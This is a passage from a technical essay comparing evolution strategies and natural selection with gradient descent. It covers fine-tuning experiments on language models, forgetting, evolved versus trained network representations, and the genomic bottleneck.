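**Large mutations.** The proof by Whitelam and colleagues assumes that the loss is nearly linear over the length of a mutation. In the one-weight example, the exact average step at $\sigma = 0.1$ is −0.0089, close to the predicted −0.01. At $\sigma = 1$, the formula predicts −1, but the exact average is about −0.35. Whitelam and colleagues found that networks could still learn when mutations were too large for the correspondence to hold, but that learning stopped when they were larger still. Some biological mutations also have large effects, and a single one can carry an organism across a gap that a series of small steps could not.

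Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic prove in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* that repeatedly choosing the best of many small mutations approaches gradient descent as the number of mutants grows. They exclude algorithms that recombine individuals. Grimmer's proof also requires asexual reproduction, because it divides a large population into lineages that must never exchange genes. It shows that each lineage's average takes a gradient step plus a particular kind of random noise.

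Evolutionary search can still be equivalent to gradient descent when organisms mate, since Lande's equation describes a randomly mating population. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* notes that such predictions assume an infinite population and traits that depend on very many genes of tiny effect. Mating causes problems when genes work only in combination. If an organism has one copy each of two unlinked genes that it needs together, and it mates with one that has neither, only a quarter of the offspring will inherit both.

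**Changing network structure.** Gradient descent adjusts only the connections a network already has, because a missing connection has no weight and so no slope to follow. Evolution can add neurons and connections, as it did in the butterflies whose mushroom bodies grew about eightfold. Whitelam and colleagues exclude such changes from their result. Their comparison covers only the training of weights, whereas some critics think evolution's more important product was the brain's learning rules.

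**Diverse populations.** Whitelam and colleagues average over networks that do not affect one another, but in many evolutionary algorithms the best individuals replace the rest, and a population can explore several hills at once. If half of it is on one hill and half on another, the average individual may be in the valley between them, so the slope there is of little use for predicting what will happen next. Lande's equation has a similar limitation because it assumes normally distributed traits. *An Alternative to the Breeder’s and Lande’s Equations* (Houchmandzadeh, 2013) points out that the related breeder's equation relies on the parents' genotypes being normally distributed, which nobody can observe directly.

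Some algorithms deliberately use diversity. In *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Conti, Madhavan and colleagues combine ES with a population of novelty-seeking agents, a method designed for tasks in which following the reward leads to a dead end.

Gradient descent normally has a fixed loss function, but an organism's fitness often depends on the traits of other organisms. Lande considers size in animals that compete for mates or food. Larger individuals win more contests, so average size increases. Each individual then faces larger rivals, and the advantage of any given size falls. Size can therefore evolve past the value that would maximise mean fitness. Lande adds a term to the equation for this effect, and thinks such maladaptive evolution must be fairly common.

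A changing environment is a smaller problem for the equation. The population still moves uphill in each generation, but the landscape also changes, so mean fitness may not rise. Both problems can also arise when AI systems train by competing with one another, because each system's loss then depends on its rivals.

### The same direction at a different cost

Even when mutation and gradient descent move a network in the same direction on average, they can need very different amounts of computation. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a random mutation points within a given angle of the gradient step. For an angle of 60 degrees, the chance is one in three with two weights, about one in 17 with ten weights, and about one in 20 million with 100 weights. Selection can also use mutations at wider angles, but each contributes little useful movement.

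In the digit experiment, Zhang and colleagues estimated that ES would need a correlation of about 20% with the true gradient to roughly match gradient descent. A simulation with that much noise reached 98.99% accuracy after 40,000 updates, compared with 99.11% for gradient descent. Reaching a 20% correlation took about 274,000 mutants per update, 27 times as many as before for about five times the correlation.

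Backpropagation calculates all 3.27 million slopes with about as much computation as running the network three times, while ES has to run the network 274,000 times to get a much noisier estimate. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not recommend ES for tasks where the correct answers are known and the gradient is easy to calculate.

The difference is smaller in reinforcement learning, where gradient methods must also estimate the slope from noisy trials. ES is easy to spread across many computers because they exchange only scores and the random seeds that generate the mutations, not millions of slopes. Combining the results can still be slow. It took about 90 seconds per update in the digit experiment, but Zhang and colleagues cut this to 1.4 seconds by having each mutant change at most 5,000 weights.

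Evolutionary search needs more computation than gradient descent, which limits how much the equivalence can support the argument for narrow AI. If mutation fails to produce an ability in a given number of trials, gradient descent might still produce it with the same amount of computation, even when both follow the same slope.

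## Experiments that train networks by evolution and by gradients

Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 mutants per update to train a network with about 3 million weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies (ES) to train language models with billions of weights, with only 30 mutants per update. Most researchers had assumed that models this large would need impractically large populations. Other researchers have since trained the same models with ES and with gradient methods, and compared how each method changes the weights and what it makes the model forget.

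### Fine-tuning with 30 mutants

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a pretrained model to a particular task. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned seven language models, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, on Countdown puzzles. In each puzzle, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can turn 100, 50, 6 and 3 into 950 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

Their version of ES standardises the mutants' scores in each round before averaging the mutations. It changes the weights of the current model, the parent, by

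$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of mutants and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Mutant $i$ is the parent plus a mutation $\sigma\epsilon_i$, where $\epsilon_i$ is random noise and $\sigma$ is its scale. $Z_i$ is the mutant's score minus the average score of the mutants, measured in standard deviations. The parent therefore moves toward mutants that scored above average and away from those that scored below it.

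Qiu and colleagues compared ES, which tries out different weights, with two gradient-based forms of reinforcement learning, which try out different words. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation to get the answer's "advantage". Suppose two of eight answers are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Gradient descent then makes the words of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, with a limit on how much each update can change the probabilities. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, usually needs a second network to estimate how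 much reward to expect.

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | PPO | GRPO (better of two versions) | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Given the same number of puzzle evaluations as the other methods, ES did best with all seven models. It raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO. Qiu and colleagues tuned the gradient methods separately for each model but used the same settings for ES on every model, which should have favoured the gradient methods.

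The smallest model shows a weakness of GRPO. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of being right, more than 99% of groups of eight contain no right answer. If only right answers earn a reward, every advantage in such a group is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES can avoid this problem because changing the weights directly may produce a better model to continue from.

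In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for giving short answers. With little or no penalty for departing from the original model, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Models trained with ES did not, even with no penalty. Their explanation is that ES improves the average score of many mutated copies of a model, so a trick that works for only one set of weights has little influence.

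### Populations of up to a million

Sarkar and colleagues used much larger populations. The main obstacle was that every mutant needs its own random change to every weight, and computer chips are slow to generate and move so many numbers. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, each mutant needs about 16.8 million random numbers. The researchers' method, EGGROLL, builds each mutation by multiplying two thin matrices. In the simplest version these are a single column and a single row, so the mutation needs only 8,192 random numbers. One such mutation can change the matrix only in a very restricted way, but a weighted sum of thousands of them can change it in any way. EGGROLL trained billion-weight models with large populations about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES.

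Sarkar and colleagues pretrained a small language model from scratch using populations of up to 1,048,576. The model was a recurrent network, which reads text one character at a time and carries a summary forward. All its weights were 8-bit integers, and its only nonlinearity came from cutting off numbers too large for that format. Its loss on unseen text was 3.40 bits per byte, lower (better) than the 3.58 of a Transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation. These losses correspond roughly to choosing among 10.6 and 12 equally likely characters, respectively.

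The experiment shows that ES can pretrain a network that gradient methods would struggle with, and that extra computation can partly make up for limited data. Large populations were essential, since a population of two did much worse on the same data. The comparison does not show that ES is the better training method, because the two networks had different architectures and number formats. The largest population also took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as backpropagation.

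Sarkar and colleagues also proved how small mutations must be for ES to follow the ordinary gradient in a very large network. If each of $d$ weights changes by a random amount of typical size $\sigma$, the whole mutation has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. The length therefore grows with the network unless $\sigma$ shrinks. Under mild conditions on the score near the current weights, there are three cases:

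- If $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{d}$, mutations become ever shorter. The score looks like a straight slope over that distance, and the ES update approaches the gradient.
- If $\sigma$ shrinks exactly as fast as $1/\sqrt{d}$, mutations keep the same length, and the landscape's bends can still affect the update.
- If $\sigma$ shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit, even on some smooth landscapes.

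For landscapes described by cubic formulas, the gap between the ES update and the gradient is generally proportional to $\sigma^2 d$. If a network has 100 times as many weights, $\sigma$ must be cut to a tenth to keep the gap the same. The theorem makes the earlier small-mutation equivalence more precise, but it describes a limit and doesn't establish whether a given $\sigma$ is small enough for a particular network.

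Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, prove that with low-rank mutations, EGGROLL's average update need not be the gradient of any score. They construct a smooth landscape with a peak that the average update pushes the weights away from. The counterexample depends on mutations long enough to reach places where the landscape bends in complicated ways. On any quadratic landscape, the average update equals the gradient exactly. Using the simplest mutations adds only 0.098% to the variance of the estimate for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix.

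### Similar accuracy, different weights

Two training methods can change a model in different ways and still produce equal scores. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion weights by ES and by GRPO, using 200 training examples for each of four tasks.

| Task | Accuracy before (%) | GRPO | ES, 100 updates | ES, 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
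| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

With 100 updates, ES averaged 75.7% and GRPO 76.2%. But ES evaluated 600,000 answers per task (30 mutants × 200 questions × 100 updates), while GRPO used about 40,000. Each GRPO answer takes about four times as much computation, mainly because of backpropagation, so ES used 3.7 times as much computation in total. With 300 updates, it used 11 times as much. Qiu and colleagues had found that ES did far better on Countdown with equal numbers of evaluations, so ES's efficiency seems to depend heavily on the model and the settings.

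Hoy and colleagues then trained the model on the four tasks one after another and measured how far its weights had moved from their starting values. After each task, ES had moved them 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO. GRPO left about 88% of the weights almost unchanged, compared with 2% to 4% for ES.

Most of this movement is a random walk. In most directions, changing the weights has almost no effect on the task. The gradient there is close to zero, so gradient descent hardly moves. ES still moves, because the average of 30 random mutations is not zero and nothing pulls the weights back. If every direction were flat, the expected squared distance after $T$ updates would be

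$$\frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

With $\alpha = 0.00075$, 100 updates, 4.02 billion weights and 30 mutants, the formula gives a distance of about 87, and the measured distance after the first task was 87.3. After four tasks, the formula gives about 174, and the measured distance was 173.

The two sets of changes were almost perpendicular, yet Hoy and colleagues found no loss barrier between the resulting models. They mixed the two models' weights in different proportions, such as half and half, and tested the mixtures. Accuracy changed smoothly, and some mixtures beat both originals, whereas a barrier should have made the mixtures do badly. The researchers conclude that both methods find a similar useful change, but that ES also changes the weights a great deal in ways that mostly do not matter for the task.

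That movement can affect performance on other tasks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four rounds of ES training, while GRPO raised it to 78.3%. Hoy and colleagues also measured how much training on one task changed the model's output probabilities on the other three. Relative to the change on the trained task, this drift averaged 0.53 for ES and 0.23 for GRPO, but the ES figure varied so much across three runs that the size of the difference is very uncertain.

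Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities through new training. In a single run with a smaller Llama model, accuracy on Countdown was about 37% just after training on it with either method. After training on three more tasks, accuracy on Countdown had fallen to 20% with ES but risen to 40% with GRPO. Immanuel Abdi and colleagues had earlier found serious forgetting under ES in other small models. In one exception to this pattern, ES raised the Qwen model's score on a test of following instructions by 2.2 points, while GRPO lowered it by 1.3.

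Qiu and colleagues reported that the model's outputs changed less under ES than under GRPO, but their experiment involved only the task of giving short answers. Hoy and colleagues also found slightly less change under ES on Countdown, the first task, and the greater drift under ES appeared mainly on tasks the model was not being trained on. Moving the model in a purely random direction hurt its performance on unrelated tests in much the same way as moving it in the ES direction, which suggests that ES causes forgetting mainly through the random walk. Using more mutants might therefore reduce forgetting, since by the formula four times as many would halve the distance.

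### Better parents from worse offspring

A population of 30 works because ES can improve the parent even when almost none of the mutants score higher than it does. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) tracked how many mutants beat their parent while ES trained a 7-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles. At first a good share of them did. Partway through training the share fell to about zero, yet the parent kept improving. The same happened on Countdown, and in a network with 60,000 weights that learned to recognise digits.

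An algorithm that accepts only better mutants would have stopped at that point. ES can continue because it uses the differences between mutants, not their scores relative to the parent. In a large network, all mutations have nearly the same length, so they do roughly the same amount of damage. Suppose the parent solves 70% of the puzzles and a typical mutant solves 58%. A mutant that moved slightly in a useful direction might solve 59%, and one that moved the other way might solve 57%. Both are worse than the parent, but ES can use the difference between them to work out which way to move.

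The parent avoids most of the damage because its step is much shorter than a mutation. With $\sigma = 0.001$, each mutation is about 84 long. The step is about 7.6 long, because the random parts of the 30 mutations partly cancel and $\alpha$ is only half of $\sigma$. In Dailey and colleagues' model, damage is proportional to the square of the distance, so the step does about 1/120 as much damage as a mutation. The 12-point drop in the example shrinks to 0.1 points, which even a small useful movement can outweigh.

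The useful movement is indeed small. In the model, the expected step along the gradient is at most $\alpha$, while the random movement in other directions is about $\alpha\sqrt{(d-1)/N}$. For 7 billion weights and 30 mutants, the ratio is

$$\frac{\text{noise}}{\text{signal}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{7 \times 10^9}{30}} \approx 15{,}000$$

The model therefore moves about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. For the earlier digit network, with 3.27 million weights and 10,000 mutants, the same formula gives a ratio of 18. That limits the correlation with the gradient to at most about 5.5%, not far above the 3.9% that Zhang and colleagues measured.

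Adding mutants reduces the noise but does not increase the signal. In the Sudoku experiment, the improvement per update levelled off at about 30 mutants, because the remaining noise had little effect.

Smaller mutations would produce more offspring that beat the parent, but training would make much less progress, because scores vary irregularly over very short distances and this hides the small differences between good and bad directions. Very large mutations also fail, because the damage they do no longer depends mainly on how useful the direction is. The best size is in between, and at that size every mutant can be worse than the parent.

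Dailey and colleagues also tried moving the parent only toward the best of the 30 mutants, over a much shorter distance. The model improved, but less than with the usual weighted average, so the losing mutants also contain useful information.

### What pretraining contributes

The language models that Qiu, Hoy and Dailey fine-tuned had all been pretrained by gradient descent. Gan and Isola, who found random changes that improve pretrained models, think pretraining matters more than the choice of fine-tuning method. Good solutions are so rare near an untrained network that finding one requires a structured search such as gradient descent. When they made random changes to a small network for continuing curves before pretraining it, its predictions hardly changed. They argue that gradient descent, evolution and even random guessing can all find improvements near a large pretrained model.

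Their results fit the start of the Sudoku run, when many mutants beat the parent. As fine-tuning continued, mutants at that distance stopped beating the parent. Guessing around the starting point would then find nothing better than the improved parent, but ES could still use the differences between mutants to keep improving.

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) are more critical of ES in *HYPER-ES*, calling it "highly ineffective" when it searches all the weights of a language model. They prove that, as the number of weights grows, even the best-aligned mutation in a limited population becomes almost perpendicular to the gradient, and the useless parts of the updates accumulate as drift.

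To address this, they use gradient descent to find the directions. They first run GRPO for seven steps on each of up to ten subsets of the training data. An evolutionary algorithm then searches for the best way to combine the resulting changes. For the smallest model, this means adjusting only 960 numbers. The combined method was about 1% better than GRPO alone on mathematical tests and used 10% fewer gradient updates.

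The proof agrees with the measurements by Hoy and colleagues, but it doesn't show that ES is ineffective. A mutation can be almost perpendicular to the gradient and still help if movement in the other directions does little harm. Gu and colleagues tested models with at most about 1.5 billion weights, and Gan and Isola found fewer helpful changes around small models.

### The same picture from different networks

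*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal workings of networks that produce the same output after different kinds of training. The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a system in which people breed pictures. Each picture is drawn by a small network that takes the coordinates of each point and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. Users choose the pictures they like, and an algorithm called NEAT mutates and recombines the networks behind them, sometimes adding neurons or connections.

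One line of pictures led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull's network in a standard layered form that does the same calculation, then used gradient descent to train a new network to draw the same skull. The two networks' pictures matched. However, changing one weight in the evolved network smoothly opened the skull's mouth, while changing single weights in the trained network mostly distorted the picture incoherently.

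Each neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture. According to *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), neurons in a network trained to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had asymmetric patterns that did not follow the butterfly's main structures.

Kumar and colleagues call the disorganised kind of network a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate mechanisms handle what should be a single concept, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another. For example, changing a person's hair colour also changes the leaves in the background. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each concept and keeps different concepts separate.

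They hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce fractured, entangled networks, including large language models. Such a model could do well on familiar problems but fail to apply a principle where training examples are scarce. It could also be hard to teach, because improving one copy of a concept would not improve the others. The arithmetic rules of thumb that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models look like fracture. But one network that draws a skull is weak evidence about models trained on much of human writing, because training on such varied data may favor reusable concepts.

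The comparison also does not isolate the effect of using evolution instead of gradient descent, because the two setups differed in other ways. Picbreeder had no fixed target, its networks grew as they evolved, and people did the selecting. The gradient-trained network had a fixed structure and was trained to copy a single picture. Kumar and colleagues expect evolutionary algorithms with a fixed goal to produce fractured networks too. They think gradient descent could do better if it were used to search for novelty, but note that no established method does this yet.

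Later studies have tested parts of this explanation. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human users with AI models that can interpret images. When weights were changed in one of the resulting networks, which drew a skull, the output was usually still a skull. This network was less fractured than the gradient-trained one, but no single weight neatly controlled a feature such as the mouth. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find solutions built from reusable parts, but only within a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns. Architecture may therefore account for some of the difference Kumar and colleagues saw.

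Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether better-organised networks forget less. For example, a hand-built network can represent both sides of the V-shaped function $y = |x|$ with a single slope, $y = k|x|$. If further training on positive inputs raises $k$ from 1 to 1.1, the left side steepens equally, and training the right side back to a slope of 1 restores the left. In an ordinary trained network, the same weights may affect the two sides in unrelated ways, so adjusting one side can damage the other.

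Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks on part of their inputs, first toward a variation and then back to the original, and measured the error on the remaining inputs. Unified networks forgot much less than ordinary ones, both on simple functions and on Picbreeder images. They lost this advantage when the variation did not suit their internal organisation, and could also lose it when the variation differed too much from the original. Lehman and Stanley also added a term to the loss function that made new networks copy the unified organisation, and these networks forgot less too. This suggests that gradient descent can produce well-organised networks when the loss rewards organisation as well as the right output. Lehman and Stanley are two of the four people who first proposed the hypothesis, and their test networks were tiny, so independent tests on language models would be more convincing.

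### How far the methods are interchangeable

ES and GRPO reach similar accuracy when fine-tuning a pretrained model on a single task, and neither requires an explanation of why an answer is right. ES is less suitable for a developer who wants the model to keep its other abilities, because it makes many changes to the model that the task does not require.

The case that evolution and gradient descent are interchangeable is much weaker for building a capable model from scratch. The model that Sarkar and colleagues evolved was tiny, and the run with the largest population took 180 times as many GPU-hours as backpropagation. Evolution strategies can fine-tune language models, but they start from models pretrained with gradients, so their success does not show that evolution could have produced those models.

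None of these experiments links blind fitting to narrowness. When Hoy and colleagues used ES to train their model on Countdown and then mathematics, its chemistry accuracy rose from 63% to about 69% before any chemistry training. GRPO produced little such transfer. The Picbreeder networks, which adapted most coherently, came from random mutations, although the people choosing among the pictures could see them. Those networks were not fractured, so random changes alone are not enough to make a network fractured.

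## Which part of evolution network training resembles

Gradient descent changes a network's connections directly, whereas natural selection affects a brain's connections only indirectly. Selection changes which genes are common, those genes guide the brain's growth, and the brain then learns from experience. People who agree that gradient descent searches in much the same way as natural selection can therefore still disagree about which of these stages corresponds to network training.

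The choice of analogy affects the argument for narrow AI. If training is like learning within a lifetime, a trained network is comparable to an adult who has practised certain skills. If training is like evolution, the network is closer to a newborn animal, with most of its learning still to come.

### Five comparisons

Network training is traditionally compared to learning in a single lifetime. *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), a question on the forum LessWrong, gives an argument for this comparison. Natural selection shaped the brain's architecture, its initial connections and the rules by which experience changes them. In AI, engineers choose all of these, including gradient descent as the learning rule. Gradient descent therefore corresponds to the brain's learning rules rather than to natural selection.

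Jacob Buckman disagrees, and in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares training with evolution and in-context learning with human learning. Pretraining slowly compresses human writing into weights, just as evolution compressed the experience of countless ancestors into DNA. Afterwards, both a person and a model can pick up a new skill from an explanation or a few examples.

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, called pretraining "crappy evolution" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He argues that nobody knows how to rerun evolution, but imitating documents from the internet also produces a system with a lot of built-in knowledge, which further training can improve. Because the method is so different, he thinks the result is more like a "ghost" than an animal.

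Patel objected that evolution gave people an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed. He said pretraining stores facts and, separately, builds circuits for abilities such as in-context learning. He suspects the facts are a hindrance and would like to remove most of them, leaving a "cognitive core".

*Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (Kaznatcheev and Kording, 2022) applies evolution to the whole research field. It treats each year's conference papers as a generation of algorithms. The algorithms vary, later papers inherit features from earlier ones, and some features spread while others disappear. On this view, a published algorithm corresponds to a genome and training to development, the process that turns a genome into an adult organism.

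None of these writers gives a full list of predictions, but their comparisons suggest different answers to the same questions.

| What training corresponds to | Data it should need | Forgetting | What a new system starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime learning (CuriousApe11) | About as much as a person gets | Gradual | A design and a learning rule |
| Evolution (Buckman) | Far more than one lifetime's worth | Sudden losses are possible | A compressed record of past experience |
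| A substitute for evolution (Karpathy) | A great deal of human writing | No clear prediction | Knowledge and skills copied from people |
| The search for a learning algorithm (Patel's view of evolution) | Far more than one lifetime's worth | Facts may go while the ability to learn stays | A way of learning, with few facts |
| Development (Kaznatcheev and Kording) | Less as designs improve | No clear prediction | A published design |

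### Data, forgetting and separate phases

Buckman points out that language models train on several orders of magnitude more text than a person with a similar command of language reads. The gap is also large in vision. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, mentions a system for answering questions about images trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. A child who asked one question every second, without a break, would need about four months to collect as many.

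This counts against the comparison with lifetime learning only if the child starts from nothing. Zador argues that much of an animal's behaviour is present at birth. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Even human infants have evolved wiring that makes some things easy to learn. Zador therefore describes learning as a process nested inside evolution, and thinks that network training has to do the work of both. In his view, "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning". Comparing training with both processes better explains why it needs so much data than comparing it with either alone.

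Kaznatcheev and Kording would add that a network also inherits something, because its design reflects decades of trial and error by researchers. That trial and error amounts to a second source of data. For example, a convolutional network applies the same filters across a picture, so it doesn't have to learn that an object can appear anywhere in it.

Catastrophic forgetting in networks is weak evidence for Buckman's comparison. It does differ from human forgetting, because people's skills fade but rarely vanish suddenly. Evolution also loses abilities, as when the ancestors of humans lost the ability to make vitamin C, but not for the same reason as networks. If an animal gets enough vitamin C from its food, selection no longer removes mutations that break the gene for making it. This loss resembles the random drift that Hoy and colleagues saw when they fine-tuned a model with evolution strategies.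 Gradient descent makes a network forget mainly by changing weights that an old skill still needs.

He has a stronger case on the separation between training and use. Developers usually fix a model's weights before releasing it, much as an animal's genome is fixed before it starts to learn. But what a person learns can last for decades, while in-context learning is temporary. Karpathy compares the text in a model's input to working memory and the knowledge in its weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. If this comparison is right, in-context learning corresponds to only a small part of human learning. The separation is also partly an engineering choice, since developers could keep training a model while people use it.

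In-context learning may itself involve a kind of gradient descent, which would also complicate a strict division into evolution and learning. Karpathy described research in which a network received pairs of numbers that lay on a line and had to continue the pattern. Its internal workings somewhat resembled gradient descent, and researchers could also set a network's weights by hand so that it performed gradient descent. He stressed that nobody knows how far this applies to language models.

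### How much a genome can hold

The strongest argument against equating a trained network with a genome is about size. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, so it can store two bits:

$$3 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 6 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 0.75 \text{ gigabytes}$$

Zador estimates that the human brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 synapses (connections) each, or 100 trillion synapses. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits, so listing where every connection goes would take about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits.

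| | Storage | Compared with the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 0.75 gigabytes | 1 |
| Language model with a trillion 16-bit weights | 2 terabytes | 2,700 times |
| List of the brain's connections | 460 terabytes | 620,000 times |

These figures are storage capacities, and the useful information may be much less. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, point out that much of the genome is to some degree random, so it probably holds far less than 6 billion bits. Many of a trained network's weights are redundant too. But under any plausible correction, the genome still could not list every connection in the brain.

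The size comparison supports Kaznatcheev and Kording's choice of what corresponds to the genome. Karpathy's *nanochat*, a program for training and running a minimal chatbot, has about 8,000 lines of code. At 40 characters a line, that is roughly a third of a megabyte, not counting the software it relies on. Training expands this short description into a much larger set of weights, as development expands a genome into a brain.

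Patel is therefore right that evolution cannot have handed down anything like a trained network, but it may still have handed down more than a learning algorithm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, replies that evolution supplies a lot of knowledge, or the seeds of it, in remarkably few bits. Zador's examples support him. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Rats avoid the smell of fox urine without learning that foxes are dangerous.

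### Squeezing a network through a genomic bottleneck

Zador calls the limited capacity of the genome the "genomic bottleneck". The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so its genome has room to specify each synapse. A mammal's genome has to specify rules instead. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size.

Zador suggests that this limit may be useful. Rules that serve many parts of the brain cannot depend on the details of one task, so they may generalise better. The visual and auditory parts of the cortex, for instance, have quite similar wiring. He also notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome over 40 times larger than a human's, so our genome could have been larger. This is only weak evidence that a small genome is an advantage, because very large genomes consist mostly of repeated sequences and do not necessarily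 contain more instructions.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea with two artificial networks. The larger one performs a task. The smaller one, the "genome", takes the labels of two neurons in the larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers repeated three steps:

1. Train the larger network briefly on its task.
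2. Train the smaller network to predict the larger network's weights.
3. Replace the larger network's weights with those predictions.

The smaller network, or genome, could generate a larger one that worked before it had any training of its own. On handwritten digits, a genome of 1,973 numbers generated a network with 636,010 adjustable numbers that was 94% accurate without training, while an ordinarily trained network reached 98%. A genome of 613 numbers generated a network that was 79% accurate. Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to chance, so the genome encoded more than the weights' general range.

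Whether the bottleneck helped with new tasks depended on the case:

- Networks from the digit genome learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than networks with random weights.
- A genome for classifying photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers in about one pass through the data instead of 20. Copying all the original weights worked equally well but required 92 times as many numbers.
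- When the researchers transferred only the first two layers of the photograph network, the genome's version learned faster than a direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch.
- A simulated cheetah from a compressed network adapted to stronger gravity faster than one with directly copied weights. Uncompressed training had often led to odd tricks, such as tumbling on its head, which did not work well in the new conditions.

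These results support Mowshowitz's point that a small genome can carry specific skills. They give less support to the idea that a bottleneck produces better learners. In the photograph experiment, a compressed network started at a higher level but improved at the same rate as any other. Shuvaev and colleagues selected for performance at birth, not learning speed, so the experiment could not show what selection for fast learning would do.

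The method also differs from biology in that it uses gradient descent for both networks and writes what the larger network learns back into the genome. Animals do not normally pass on learned connections in their genes. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that the result is similar to the Baldwin effect, which Hinton and Nowlan simulated without writing anything learned back into the genome.

Other researchers have let selection act on the wiring rules. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who used evolution strategies to adjust the probability of connections between different types of neuron. The resulting networks could do simple computations and control movement without learning. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) uses gradient training instead. It finds that networks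 with a bottleneck match directly trained ones on two memory tasks, and that their weights are far more compressible. So a small genome does not necessarily limit an animal to simple behaviour.

### How many bits selection can add

The genome's capacity limits what evolution can pass on, and so does the rate at which selection can add information to it. In 1999 the physicist David MacKay estimated this rate with a model in which each of $G$ sites in the genome has a good or a bad version, and fitness is the number of good ones. Each generation produces twice as many offspring as can survive, and the fitter half survives.

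Without sex, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. Intuitively, choosing one half of the offspring over the other conveys a single bit. With sex, the gain can be on the order of $\sqrt{G}$ bits, because mating reshuffles the sites and the offspring differ in many places at once.

Suppose a genome has 100 million sites, half of them with the good version, and mating shuffles them thoroughly. The number of good versions per offspring has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10^8 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 5{,}000$. Keeping the better half of the offspring raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 4,000 good versions, which MacKay would count as 4,000 bits. Real genomes would gain less if the value of one site depends on many others.

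MacKay's estimate is disputed. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, a postscript to a 1995 paper, restates that paper's limit of a small fraction of a bit per generation, even with sex. Hledík and colleagues explain that such strict limits came from models that left out chance. They measure information by how far selection moves a population away from what would probably have evolved without it, and prove that the gain per generation is at most

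$$k\,N\,C$$

Here $N$ is the population size, $C$ measures how much fitness varies, and $k$ is 1 without sex and 2 when selection acts on both parents. If half the population reproduces equally and the other half not at all, $C$ is one bit. A population of 10,000 could then gain at most 10,000 bits per generation without sex, or 20,000 when selection acts on both parents. Selection approaches these limits only when it is weak. Very strong selection on a single site may gain as little as one bit for each unit of $C$.

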